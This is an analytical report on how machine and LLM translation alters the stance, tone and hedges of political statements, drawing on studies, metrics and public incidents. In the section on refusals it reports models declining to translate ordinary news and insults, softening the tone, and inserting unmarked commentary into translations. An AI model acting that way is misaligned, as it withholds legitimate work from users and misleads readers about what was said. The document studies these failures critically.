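The test of cultural knowledge is better controlled, because the same models labelled both versions. The researchers asked the LLMs to translate from the perspective of a married, educated man from the target country. This lowered agreement with the original labels by an average of 0.0085 compared with the plain prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The difference is tiny, though statistically significant overall, and it was not significant for Bengali alone.

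The individual examples are more worrying than the average because they show that the same prompt can make one sentence more intense and another milder. Under the cultural prompt, "I feel uneasy" became the equivalent of "this is driving me crazy", while "suicide" became "dark thoughts". A slang insult that can be affectionate in English became just "woman" in Greek.

Haznitrama and Oh's finding that cultural notes helped slightly is compatible with this result. They gave the models information about the languages rather than a persona, and their criteria included whether the translation suited the listener. A translation that turns a blunt complaint into a locally acceptable one could score well on that criterion and still change the label. An embassy trying to judge how angry a foreign minister is needs a translation that keeps the bluntness.

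### Stable averages and altered quotations

The best evidence that moral and emotional language survives translation comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026). Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English Reddit and Twitter posts, many of them about politics, into Polish. Human annotators had marked which English posts appealed to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Skórski trained classifiers to detect these appeals in each language and measured how often a classifier would score a random post with the appeal above a random post without it. For care on Reddit, the result was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The overall loss on each platform was at most 0.019, and detection declined most for appeals to authority.

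This is good evidence that a translated post still appeals to the same values. It is weaker evidence about intensity, because the Polish classifiers were trained on Polish translations and nobody relabelled the posts in Polish. If every translation were a little coarser than its original, the classifiers would adapt to this during training and score just as well.

Skórski also had a Claude Sonnet model check about 200 posts from each of ten groups. It found no problem in 94.6%, minor problems such as a softened tone in 3.9%, and serious errors such as a reversed meaning in 1.5%. Since the translator was also a Claude Sonnet model, the checker may have missed some errors. One post asked whether the writer was wrong for "sleeping with" someone, and the Polish used a much cruder verb. If the rate of serious errors held for the whole collection, nearly 800 posts would contain one, though this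 would barely affect a count of moral appeals.

An older study, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023), found something similar for sentiment. The researchers ran TED talks and news stories through three open translation models in five languages. Most translations changed the proportions of positive, negative and neutral text that classifiers detected, but the changes had no consistent direction, so the researchers saw no general bias.

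As with certainty, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences from parliamentary speeches, making 100 harsher and another 100 milder by the same amount. The average hostility stays the same, although one sentence in five has changed. Similarly, many individual labels changed in the depression tweets that Kabir and colleagues studied, but the overall proportions of the four labels stayed fairly close to the original ones. The drift in politeness that Havaldar and colleagues measured could also leave the average unchanged if rude sentences became politer and polite ones became ruder.

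When journalists quote politicians, they pick the threat, the insult or the joke. *Analysing Mistranslation of Emotions in Multilingual Tweets by Online MT Tools* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of Google Translate getting such sentences wrong. In one Arabic tweet, the writer warned Yemen and Qatar that their turn would come and that "we will teach you a lesson". The English version was "Come on let's educate Yemen and Qatar", because the Arabic verb has both meanings. Another writer asked God not to forgive anyone who was proud of a bombing. The translation dropped the "not", so it became a prayer for their forgiveness.

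Saadany and colleagues checked translated tweets by hand and found that Google Translate had distorted the emotion in about 8% of those translated from Spanish into English and 61% of those translated from English into Romanian. They checked only tweets that a classifier had flagged as suspicious, so the rates for all tweets would be lower. Google Translate has presumably improved since then.

### Refusals, softening and safety training

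Developers train chatbots to avoid harmful output and often add filters that block it. Either measure can stop a model from translating harsh language that it could otherwise translate accurately. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a 2023 post by the GDELT Project, describes three problems with LLM translations of news. The models refused to translate mainstream articles. They also softened or rewrote the tone, for instance by changing "Biden" to "US President Biden" in a hostile text, or by making Kremlin statements praise Ukraine. And they inserted comments. In the post's illustration, the model adds a sentence calling a Russian statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine false, but doesn't mark it as an addition, so a reader would think that Moscow had admitted to lying.

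The post gives no counts and doesn't name the models. A related post, the GDELT Project's *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, counts refusals for a single passage, two paragraphs of Chinese news about a hair dye mishap. Google's PaLM model refused to translate it in 6 of 11 attempts.

Later tests confirm that models sometimes refuse to translate, and how often depends heavily on the text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports empty translations of general test sentences, *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) counts refusals of social media posts, and *LLMs for Translation* (2025) tests models on the memoir of an Ottoman soldier whom Austria held prisoner for 11 years.

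| Source | Text | Model | Refused or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MultiSlav* | General test sentences | GPT-3.5 | 0.55% |
| *MultiSlav* | General test sentences | PaLM 2 | 0.12% |
| *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* | Social media posts | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 3%, or up to 8% with guidelines |
| *LLMs for Translation* | Ottoman war memoir | Gemini | 14% to 23% |

The guidelines in the third row told the model to preserve profanity, so a press office that asks for a faithful translation of an insult may be less likely to get any translation at all. Whether a translation gets through can also depend on the target language. In *MultiSlav*, a filter blocked the Czech translation of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded", a sentence a news agency could easily print, but the Polish translation went through.

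Safety training does seem to cause some of these refusals. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a model trained to refuse harmful requests declined to translate a swear word into Spanish. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, gives stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 8B refused toxic texts less often after researchers trained it further on translation examples. Conventional translation systems mostly avoid the problem. For *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), developers sent unsafe texts to Google's conventional translation service because LLMs often refused them.

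Refusals can also distort an average. In Kabir and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused some tweets, and about 60% of the refused depression tweets came from the most severe group. If a model similarly refused the harshest passages in a year of wartime speeches, an analyst who left those passages out would judge the speeches calmer than they were.

None of these tests counted inserted comments or politically slanted rewriting, so the 2023 claims about both remain unconfirmed. Softening alone would not prove that safety training was responsible, because conventional systems can also soften text. Saadany and colleagues found, for example, that Google Translate had turned a racial slur into the neutral Romanian word for "black". A proper test would compare the same model's translations of the same speeches before and after its safety training.

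The GDELT Project has since moved to LLM translation. Its post *Translating Television News From Across The World* compares translations of Chinese television news and reports that Gemini 2.5's was much easier to understand than Google Translate's. The post mentions no refusals. By January 2026, Gemini had translated more than 2.4 million broadcasts for the project (Price, 2026, *Great News From GDELT Project*). Neither post gives a refusal rate, but refusals can't have been common enough to make translation at that scale impractical. Gemini also smoothed over the hesitations and false starts of live speech. That helps someone searching an archive, but it may remove something worth reporting, such as a minister's stumble over a question about troop losses.

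## Evidence on stance and on the speaker's party

A translation that changes a speaker's stance is worse than one that softens an insult, because readers of the softened insult can usually still tell which side the speaker is on. Suppose a British MP politely rejects a reform by saying, "We would gladly pass on this reform." A system that translates "pass on" as if it were "pass" could write "Nous adopterions volontiers cette réforme" ("We would gladly adopt this reform"). This keeps the topic and the polite tone but makes the MP a supporter of the reform.

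Stance is also different from sentiment. A speaker who says "We are delighted that this treaty is dead" sounds cheerful but opposes the treaty. So the sentiment results from Hartung and colleagues don't establish whether translation preserves a speaker's stance.

### Stance as something that should stay the same

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, treat stance as an invariant, meaning a property that should stay the same when a text is translated, even though nearly every word changes. In symbols, f(x) = f(T(x)), where x is the source text, T(x) is its translation and f assigns a stance to each text.

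Some texts will always break this rule, since translations and stance labels both contain mistakes. Shafiabadi and Yvon therefore adapt two classical statistical tests to look for systematic shifts over many texts. One is McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no labels for the same items. The table below uses invented data for 200 texts about a treaty.

| | Translation approves | Translation does not approve |
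| --- | --- | --- |
| Original approves | 68 | 12 |
| Original does not approve | 30 | 90 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 158 texts whose label stayed the same. Among the 42 whose label changed, 30 moved towards approval (b) and 12 moved away from it (c). If the system were equally likely to shift labels in either direction, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which here is 18² / 42 = 7.71. For such a system, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this system probably shifts texts towards approval.

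Now suppose that a second system changes the stance of 18 texts in each direction. McNemar's statistic is 0 because the changes cancel out, but 36 texts still misrepresent their speakers' stance. The risk for a single quotation depends on the share of all texts that changed, (b + c) divided by the total. That share is 21% for the first system and 18% for the second, so the two are almost equally risky to quote from, although McNemar's test flags only the first. These shares assume that the quoted sentence is chosen at random, and journalists don't choose quotations that way.

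The other test is the two-proportion Z-test. In its textbook form, it compares the share of approving texts in two groups and divides the difference by the variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the share in both groups together. In the table, 40% of the originals and 49% of the translations express approval, which gives z = 1.81. This is below the 5% threshold of 1.96, so the test does not detect the shift that McNemar's test detected in the same data. It treats the originals and translations as unrelated texts, so it ignores that most translations kept the stance of their original. It is better suited to comparing separate groups, such as the speeches of two parties.

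### Twelve models and the limits of a label

Shafiabadi and Yvon first ran the tests on translations they had deliberately distorted, and the results varied with the degree of distortion. They then evaluated twelve multilingual models. None reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested (French to English and English to French count as two directions).

This standard is strict, because a single bad direction fails a model. Some failures could also be due to chance. At the 5% threshold, a faultless model tested in ten directions would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one, unless the researchers made the threshold stricter to allow for this. Twelve failures out of twelve are harder to attribute to chance. Still, a model that fails could handle stance well in most directions, so an embassy would want results for the language pair it uses.

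A statistically significant shift can be very small. If 510 of 20,000 texts moved towards approval and 430 moved away, the statistic would be 6.81, well over the threshold, but the net change would be only 0.4% of the texts. Anyone who runs these tests should therefore publish both counts, b and c, alongside the result.

The labels are a bigger worry because the equation assumes that f works equally well in both languages. A classifier that recognises irony in English but not in Polish would label the stance differently even after a perfect translation. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found that a classifier for political conflict did better on machine-translated text than on text written by people, perhaps because machine translation uses a narrower vocabulary. A label can therefore change because the text has become easier to classify. Comstock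 and colleagues add that analysts need to know how sentiment is usually distributed in each language before they compare a text with its translation. A complaint that is mild by one parliament's standards may seem severe by another's.

Native speakers could check much of this with fairly little work. In the invented example, they would read the 42 texts whose label changed and a sample of the other 158, in case the classifier made the same mistake in both languages.

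For and against are also coarse categories. "We reject this treaty" and "We have reservations about this treaty" both count as against, so a system could turn every rejection into a reservation and still pass both tests. Lerner, Cave and colleagues (2025), in *Comment mesurer les biais politiques des grands modèles de langue multilingues?*, propose a finer measure. A model would learn from rough labels alone to represent the political opinion in a text as a list of numbers. Researchers could then measure how far a translation had moved from its source, even if it stayed on the same side. The drawback is that an official would find a list of numbers harder to dispute than the label "against".

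### Eight political groups in 21 languages

A translation system could also serve some politicians better than others. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested this on debates in the European Parliament, where members from different countries sit in political groups. They matched 72,234 sentences from 2009 to 2011 across 21 languages and recorded each speaker's group, country, committee and original language. They used the 23,386 sentences from 2011 for the test.

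Five open models translated every sentence in all 420 directions between the 21 languages, producing more than 9.8 million translations per model. Each model received one sentence at a time, without the rest of the speech. Lerner and Yvon scored the output against the official translations with COMET and with sBLEU, which applies the word-overlap measure BLEU to single sentences.

These scores aren't comparable between translation directions, because the same number can reflect different quality in each. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the eight groups within each direction. The group with the lowest score got 0 points, the next got 1, and so on up to 7. A group's average over all 420 rankings is called its Borda count, after a voting method. If a model translated all groups equally well, each would average about 3.5.

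With every model, the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, did well and the European United Left/Nordic Green Left (NGL), a small group to the left of the social democrats, did badly.

| Model | EPP, sBLEU | NGL, sBLEU | EPP, COMET | NGL, COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.41 | 1.09 | 6.04 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.17 | 1.41 | 6.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.17 | 1.18 | 6.64 | 0.80 |
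| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.56 | 1.08 | 6.37 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.65 | 1.06 | 5.81 | 0.34 |

The social democrats and the liberals also did well, so the models don't simply favor the right. The members who belonged to no group did nearly as badly as the NGL. Lerner and Yvon describe the pattern as majority parties against outsiders. That description fits the highest and lowest scores better than the middle ones, since two smaller groups on the right came out close to average. The Greens are even harder to place, because whether the models treated them unfairly depends on the metric. They scored between 3.44 and 3.81 on sBLEU, which is almost exactly equal treatment, but between 1.06 and 1.63 on COMET.

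### How large the gap is

A Borda count uses only rank order, so a group that came last by a hundredth of a point in all 420 directions would score 0. The sBLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100, better show the size of the gap. For translations into English by Llama 3.1 70B, the EPP averaged 41.31 and the NGL 39.76. Across the 21 target languages, the EPP's lead ranged from 0.60 points in Bulgarian to 3.08 in Portuguese.

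The source language and the model affected scores much more than the speaker's party did. The same model scored 48.7 when translating into English from Romanian and 33.2 from Lithuanian. Switching from Llama 3.1 70B to the much smaller Qwen3 4B lowered scores for translations into English by about 7.6 points on average, roughly five times the gap between the two groups.

A small average gap could still hide a few serious errors that mostly affect one group. But the NGL's 0.34 out of 7 does not mean that its speeches were barely intelligible.

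### Other explanations for the gap

All 420 translation directions use the same sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence of political bias than 420 independent results would be. If NGL members happened to use more idioms in 2011, their speeches would be harder for every model to translate into any language, and the rankings would agree closely even without political bias.

Topic is one obvious reason for such a difference, since a group that talks mostly about fishing quotas needs different vocabulary from one that talks about human rights. Lerner and Yvon tested party and topic together using analysis of variance, which separates the effects of several factors on a score, and found that both mattered. Party had a significant effect of its own on COMET in 405 to 419 of the 420 directions, depending on the model, and on sBLEU in 255 to 331.

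The study used the speaker's committee as a rough guide to topic. In the printed sample entry, an Austrian social democrat says that Europe has freedom of the press, but the listed committee is the transport committee. If committees often don't match what members talk about, some of the effect of topic will show up as an effect of party.

The original language could also explain part of the gap, because groups draw their members from different countries. British Conservatives, for example, sat with the European Conservatives and Reformists, so that group gave many speeches in English. When Lerner and Yvon tested party and original language together, the effect of party on COMET again held in almost every translation direction. The effect on sBLEU was weaker, and for Qwen3 4B it was significant in only 179 directions, fewer than half. They tested topic and original language separately, so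 the two together might explain more of the gap than either alone.

Translated text also has distinctive features, which researchers call translationese. This matters when a model has to translate the official English version of a member's Portuguese speech back into Portuguese. The model then works from a translation, and the program compares its output with the member's own words. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommend leaving such reversed pairs out of tests because they can distort the scores. Lerner and Yvon left them out, and their results didn't change.

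That doesn't remove all the translated text. When a model translates the French version of a German speech into Polish, the French source and the Polish reference are both translations, and may even be translations of a translation. An earlier dataset was built on the assumption that all the Parliament's translations since 2004 had gone through a third language. A hedge in the German could therefore be missing from the French source, from the Polish reference used to score the model, or from both.

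The official translators' choices can also affect the groups' scores differently. A committee member who thanks colleagues and cites a directive by its full title uses phrases with largely fixed equivalents in every language. A sarcastic attack can be translated well in many ways, and a model loses points on word overlap if its translation differs from the official one. It is plausible that outsiders make more attacks and fewer procedural speeches, though the study did not measure this. If they do, they would score lower even with equally good translations.

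### Are some parties harder to predict?

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) looked for the source of the gap in the models themselves. They measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words or pieces of words. Measuring perplexity requires no reference translation, so they could also use texts from national parliaments and party manifestos, covering 37 languages in all.

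In manifestos in ten languages, nationalist and radical-right parties were nearly always the hardest to predict. Their Borda counts were between 0.4 and 0.8, while social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3. Equal treatment would give a count of 2. Parties to the left of the social democrats were close to average.

Lerner and Yvon compared each model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. In the European Parliament data, the eight groups' perplexities before and after this training correlated at 0.97 or higher. They conclude that the unfairness comes from the original training on general text and that the later training hardly affects it. If so, the preference training that may discourage hedges is not the main cause of this gap.

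The link between perplexity and translation quality is less certain. Groups whose official translations were harder to predict tended to get lower scores. The correlation between perplexity and COMET was between −0.64 and −0.95 when the model was given the source sentence, and between −0.43 and −0.88 when it wasn't. With only eight groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and without the source sentence only the two Qwen models' correlations did.

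Something other than general unfamiliarity must be lowering the NGL's translation scores. Before chatbot training, the NGL's sentences were about as predictable to every model as the liberals' sentences, within about 5%. Yet the liberals got some of the best translation scores, and the NGL nearly always got the worst.

Equal perplexity is also a debatable definition of fairness. A party that invents its own slogans will surprise human readers too, and a model that predicted those slogans as easily as "I voted in favour of this report" would be wrong about how common they are in political speech. Differences in predictability are a problem if they lead a model to replace an unusual phrase with a common one. Leventhal's "more and more" may be an example, but neither study of the parties looked for such replacements.

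### Quality scores and tone

None of this establishes that the models changed the tone of NGL speeches more than that of EPP speeches. Suppose a member says, "Jamais nous ne voterons cette capitulation", and the official English is "We will never vote for this surrender". The translation "We may never vote for this surrender" would score higher on word overlap than "We shall never vote for this capitulation", even though only the latter keeps the force of the original. Shafiabadi and Yvon argue more broadly that BLEU and COMET put surface similarity and adequacy ahead of subjective meaning.

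The debates are from 2011, and parties and their vocabulary have changed since. This limits how far the results apply today, though it matters less for comparing groups. The models have at most 70 billion parameters and are far from the strongest now available. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B ranked the groups almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so better translation barely changed the order. The gap between groups may still have shrunk, because a Borda count doesn't measure its size. Lerner and Yvon want human judgments on a smaller sample before anyone acts on their findings.

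Such a sample could also connect the two lines of research. Native speakers could compare 200 NGL sentences and 200 EPP sentences with their translations, matched for topic and original language, and mark every change of stance. If they found 24 changes for the NGL and 12 for the EPP, the two-proportion test would give z = 2.10, just above the threshold. With half as many sentences and the same rates of change, z would be only 1.48, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Graham and colleagues found that researchers had overlooked statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, in past evaluations that claimed human-level machine translation.

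## Public cases of machine-translated political statements

Public incidents, unlike most of the experiments, involve real political statements and readers who relied on the translation. But few cases are known, and most are blunders that have little to do with hedges or tone.

### A thank-you that became an accusation

In a post on X written in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi thanked the Maldivian president, Mohamed Muizzu, for his good wishes on India's 77th Republic Day, January 26, 2026. In the English version given in NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*, Modi sends greetings, promises to keep working for the people of both countries and wishes Maldivians prosperity and happiness.

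In Grok's translation, the Maldives had hosted India's "Independence Day" celebrations, and "this Sukuriya government" had taken part in "anti-India campaigns". There is no Sukuriya government. The Dhivehi word for "thank you" is usually spelled "shukuriyyaa", so Grok probably mistook Modi's thanks for a name.

Nothing in the message corresponds to the anti-India campaigns in the translation. Muizzu won the presidency in 2023 after his coalition had campaigned under the slogan "India Out", which would appear often in training data with a lot of news about the two countries. Dhivehi has only a few hundred thousand speakers, so the model was probably trained on little Dhivehi text and may have relied on what usually appears near "India" and "Maldives". This guess resembles Leventhal's explanation of "more and more", and nobody has tested either.

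Even NDTV's English may not be exact. In it, Modi greets Muizzu on India's own national day, which is odd, and it omits the thanks that NDTV describes.

Users noticed the error and shared screenshots of it. Even those who could not read Dhivehi had reason to doubt the translation, because an Indian prime minister is unlikely to accuse a neighbour of hostility in a holiday greeting. NDTV reports complaints that X showed the text without a clear disclaimer, but does not report a response from X. In January, readers in India probably still had to request a translation. X began extending automatic translation worldwide in April, so a similar error could now reach people who did not request one.

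### A disputed name in Japanese subtitles

Japan controls a group of islands in the East China Sea that it calls the Senkakus. China claims them and calls them the Diaoyu Islands. In February 2025, AI subtitles from Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, used the Chinese name where the Japanese broadcast had "Senkaku". *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, from an interpreter's blog (rpstranslations, 2026), reports that the subtitles relied on Google Translate and that NHK discontinued the service.

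"Senkaku" and "Diaoyu" refer to the same islands, so the subtitle identified the right place. But a Japanese public broadcaster that writes "Diaoyu" appears to accept China's claim. Chinese newspapers routinely use that name, and a system that learns from paired texts could easily learn to treat the two names as equivalent.

NHK was already under pressure when it withdrew the whole service over one name. Six months earlier, an announcer on its Chinese-language radio news had departed from the script to call the islands Chinese territory. A fixed list of approved names would probably have prevented the subtitle error, but such a list couldn't ensure that hedges are translated correctly, because the right translation of "perhaps" depends on the sentence.

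### A chief minister declared dead

In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had died the day before. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday".

Kannada grammar may explain the error. A relative clause comes before its noun in Kannada, so the words for "who died yesterday" probably stood between the chief minister's name and the actress's. The system attached them to the wrong person. This was a mistranslation, and unlike Grok, the system invented nothing.

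Siddaramaiah's media adviser wrote to Meta asking it to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliable. Siddaramaiah also said publicly that such errors were especially dangerous in official communications. Meta apologised and told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that it had fixed the problem.

An earlier mistranslation on Facebook had worse consequences, although the person who wrote the post was not a politician. As rpstranslations recounts, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer in 2017, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours, apparently before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. Facebook apologised. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the false caption seemed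 to fit the picture. The Modi translation aroused suspicion because it didn't fit the occasion, but a gross error that fits its context can evidently fool even people whose job is to check.

### GCtranslate in Canada

The Canadian government has its own tool for translating between English and French, GCtranslate, which was trained on texts by the government's professional translators. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), a wider roll-out started on April 30, 2026, and will continue until March 2027. By June 2026 the tool had translated more than 300 million words.

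*GCtranslate*, a set of slides from Public Services and Procurement Canada, includes speeches and news releases among the documents in which errors could have serious consequences, and recommends professional translators where quality matters. It lists informal emails, Teams messages and the minutes of internal meetings as appropriate for AI translation. Including minutes is questionable, because if an official said that the department "may" fund a project and the French minutes used "financera" ("will fund"), colleagues could later hold the department to a promise it never made.

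Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warned staff to expect some mistakes from GCtranslate, and MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number in the tool's first six months. The official slides give a single example, in which "Bin" became "Poubelle". This is the correct French word for a rubbish bin, so the original presumably meant something else, perhaps a storage bin or a person called Bin. The error is a wrong word and doesn't involve modality or tone.

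The claim that the tool loses finer distinctions comes mainly from people with a stake in the matter. Nathan Prier, president of the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, a public-service union, told The Hill Times (*From chatbots to translation*) that "critical nuances are lost" in machine translation, but gave no example. He may be right, but his union also has jobs to defend. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the government's Translation Bureau plans to cut 339 jobs over five years by not replacing employees who leave. Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, whose stake is less obvious, said that a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

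None of this shows whether GCtranslate has ever turned a "may" into a "will". Many such errors would be hard to find even if they were common. In the Canada School of Public Service talk *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a director on the project, said that employees use the tool for everyday texts that never went to the Bureau. Professional translators don't see most of these texts. Errors are more likely to be noticed than on X because many Canadian officials read both languages, but the people who rely most on the tool are probably the least able to check its translations.

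The French sentence "Le ministre devrait signer vendredi" can mean that the minister is expected to sign on Friday or that the minister ought to. If GCtranslate correctly used it to translate a forecast, a reader could still take it as advice, and nobody would report that as a translation error.

### Labels and links to the original

Social networks tell readers that they are looking at a translation. X marks posts that Grok has translated and links to the original. Facebook has a similar "See original" link and lets readers rate the translation.

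A Maldivian could have used such a link to check Modi's post in seconds, but most Indians could not. Al Sharou (2026), in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation*, points out that errors often go unnoticed by users who don't know the source language, the people most likely to need a translation. These users can copy the original into a second translation program and compare the results, which would probably have exposed the errors about Modi and Siddaramaiah. This check is less likely to expose a lost hedge, because both programs may produce the same common, firmer wording.

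The label is also the same on every translated post, whether the translation is accurate or made up, so regular users have little reason to keep paying attention to it. It can disappear when someone crops a screenshot or quotes the English in an article. The false statement then circulates as the politician's own words, and the people who share it may believe the quote is real. Better warnings could at least identify the doubtful phrase.

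The Canadian Translation Bureau's *Using new language technologies and machine translation* has a much stricter rule for free online tools. It recommends them only where errors would have no consequences, and only if the output won't be distributed or a professional will revise it first. A platform that automatically translates every foreign post breaks this rule constantly, and could hardly follow it, since no company could employ enough translators to revise every post.

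Al Sharou argues for stronger corporate and regulatory accountability and considers how the European Union's Digital Services Act could help. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to public debate. Platforms usually answer complaints about falsehoods by pointing out that a user wrote them. That defence is weak here because the platform's own software wrote the false text and attributed it to someone else.

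Al Sharou also wants equitable access to information, and the two aims can conflict. A company that faces penalties for mistranslation might stop translating languages like Dhivehi, where its software is worst and human translators are scarce. Siddaramaiah's office was willing to accept a temporary halt for Kannada. Translation with occasional gross errors may be better than none for football news, but not for a threat from a neighbouring government.

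### Why a lost "perhaps" seldom makes the news

None of these incidents clearly shows a translation changing the strength of a statement. The closest is Leventhal's "meermaals" sentence, an error he caught in an article about his own laboratory. Siddaramaiah's staff could also read both languages, and they had a strong reason to care about a translation that said he had died. Few translated statements have readers with both the language skills and the motivation to catch errors.

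A translation error becomes a public case only if someone notices it, cares enough to complain and persuades others that it matters. When a translation drops a "perhaps", each of these steps can fail. The sentence is still fluent and plausible, and the bilingual readers who could spot the difference mostly read the original. Even if one of them complains, a missing adverb is less newsworthy than a translation that wrongly declares a chief minister dead.

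The invented figures below illustrate how this affects the public record. They describe a platform that translates a million political posts in a month.

| Type of error | Posts affected | Chance that an error becomes a news story | News stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented or grossly wrong content | 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 |
| Altered strength or tone | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 |

Someone counting news stories would conclude that gross errors were four times as common as altered strength, when altered strength was 2,500 times as common as gross errors. The same five stories would appear if only 50 posts had altered strength and one in 50 made the news. So nobody can tell from the stories whether a platform distorts one post in 20 or one in 20,000.

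The total amount of translation doesn't help much in estimating the error rate either. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month (the Swedish "biljon" means trillion). Even one serious error per million words would mean a million errors a month, so a handful of known incidents is compatible with almost any error rate. Colliander also reports that experts warn that important errors get harder to find as AI text sounds more natural, so a better system may produce fewer known incidents partly because its remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

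Two American traffic stops, neither involving political speech, show how much the chance of noticing a translation error depends on the kind of error. According to rpstranslations, a police officer in each stop used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search. In Pennsylvania in 2018, one of the driver's answers came out as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat", which anyone could tell was wrong.

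In Kansas in 2017, a police officer used machine translation to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish output, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the officer found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. The court suppressed the evidence after professional interpreters examined the exchange. The Spanish was grammatical and nearly right, and if the officer had found nothing, the error would probably have gone unnoticed.

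Routine checking catches more errors than chance discovery does, but it still misses some. Poirier and Roy studied articles that journalists at La Presse Canadienne, the French-language service of the Canadian Press news agency, had revised after machine translation. The journalists' corrections were indispensable but not infallible, even though they were professionals with the source in front of them. Most people who read a translated post read only the translation.

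The record can also overcount translation errors. A politician who regrets a remark has a motive to blame the translation, and a newspaper with no one who speaks the language may print the excuse. Anyone compiling these cases therefore needs the original words, which news reports often leave out.

Meta fixed its Kannada translation within days of an official protest, but a missing "perhaps" is unlikely to prompt one. If companies repair their systems mainly in response to complaints, public incidents could become rarer while translations change the strength of statements as often as before.

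## How to measure a change in strength or tone

Developers mostly compare translation systems with automatic metrics, because human judges are slow and expensive. The two best known, BLEU and COMET, measure general quality. Neither separately scores how firmly a speaker commits to what they say.

### Why "will" costs so little

BLEU compares a translation with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. It calculates the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, usually multiplied by 100, and is reduced if the translation is shorter than the reference.

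Suppose the reference translation of the French minister's sentence is "We might be led to reconsider our participation." and a system writes "will" instead of "might". If the full stop counts as a word, 8 of 9 words match, as do 6 of 8 consecutive pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 sequences of four. The product of these shares is 0.317, and its fourth root is 0.75.

| Translation | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
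| "We might be led to reconsider our participation." | 100 |
| "We could be led to reconsider our participation." | 75 |
| "We will be led to reconsider our participation." | 75 |
| "We may have to reconsider our participation." | 48 |

"Could" and "will" get the same score because neither matches "might", and BLEU doesn't measure which is closer in meaning. The defensible "We may have to" scores far below the "will" version, which announces a review. In a longer text, the error barely changes the score because BLEU pools its counts over all the sentences. One wrong "will" in a 1,000-word speech that otherwise matched the reference would lower the score by roughly a quarter of a point.

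### COMET and paired test sentences

COMET is a neural network trained to predict the scores people gave to translations. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a score from these. A good synonym therefore lowers the score much less than it does under BLEU. CometKiwi does the same without a reference, and a later version, xCOMET, also marks the words it classifies as errors. Because these programs were trained on ratings of overall quality, their sensitivity to a changed modal verb depends on how heavily the raters penalized such changes.

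The most direct way to measure that sensitivity is with pairs of translations that differ in one respect. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) tested CometKiwi on 1,850 such pairs. Two translation experts took correct Greek translations of English sentences and added one error to each, for example by changing a possibility into an obligation. The table shows how often CometKiwi scored the correct version higher, and by how much on average.

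| Planted error | Correct version scored higher | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 99.3% | 0.120 |
| Negation | 99.3% | 0.105 |
| Modality | 98.0% | 0.037 |
| Number | 89.3% | 0.015 |
| Tense and aspect | 82.7% | 0.011 |
| Date and time | 72.0% | 0.003 |

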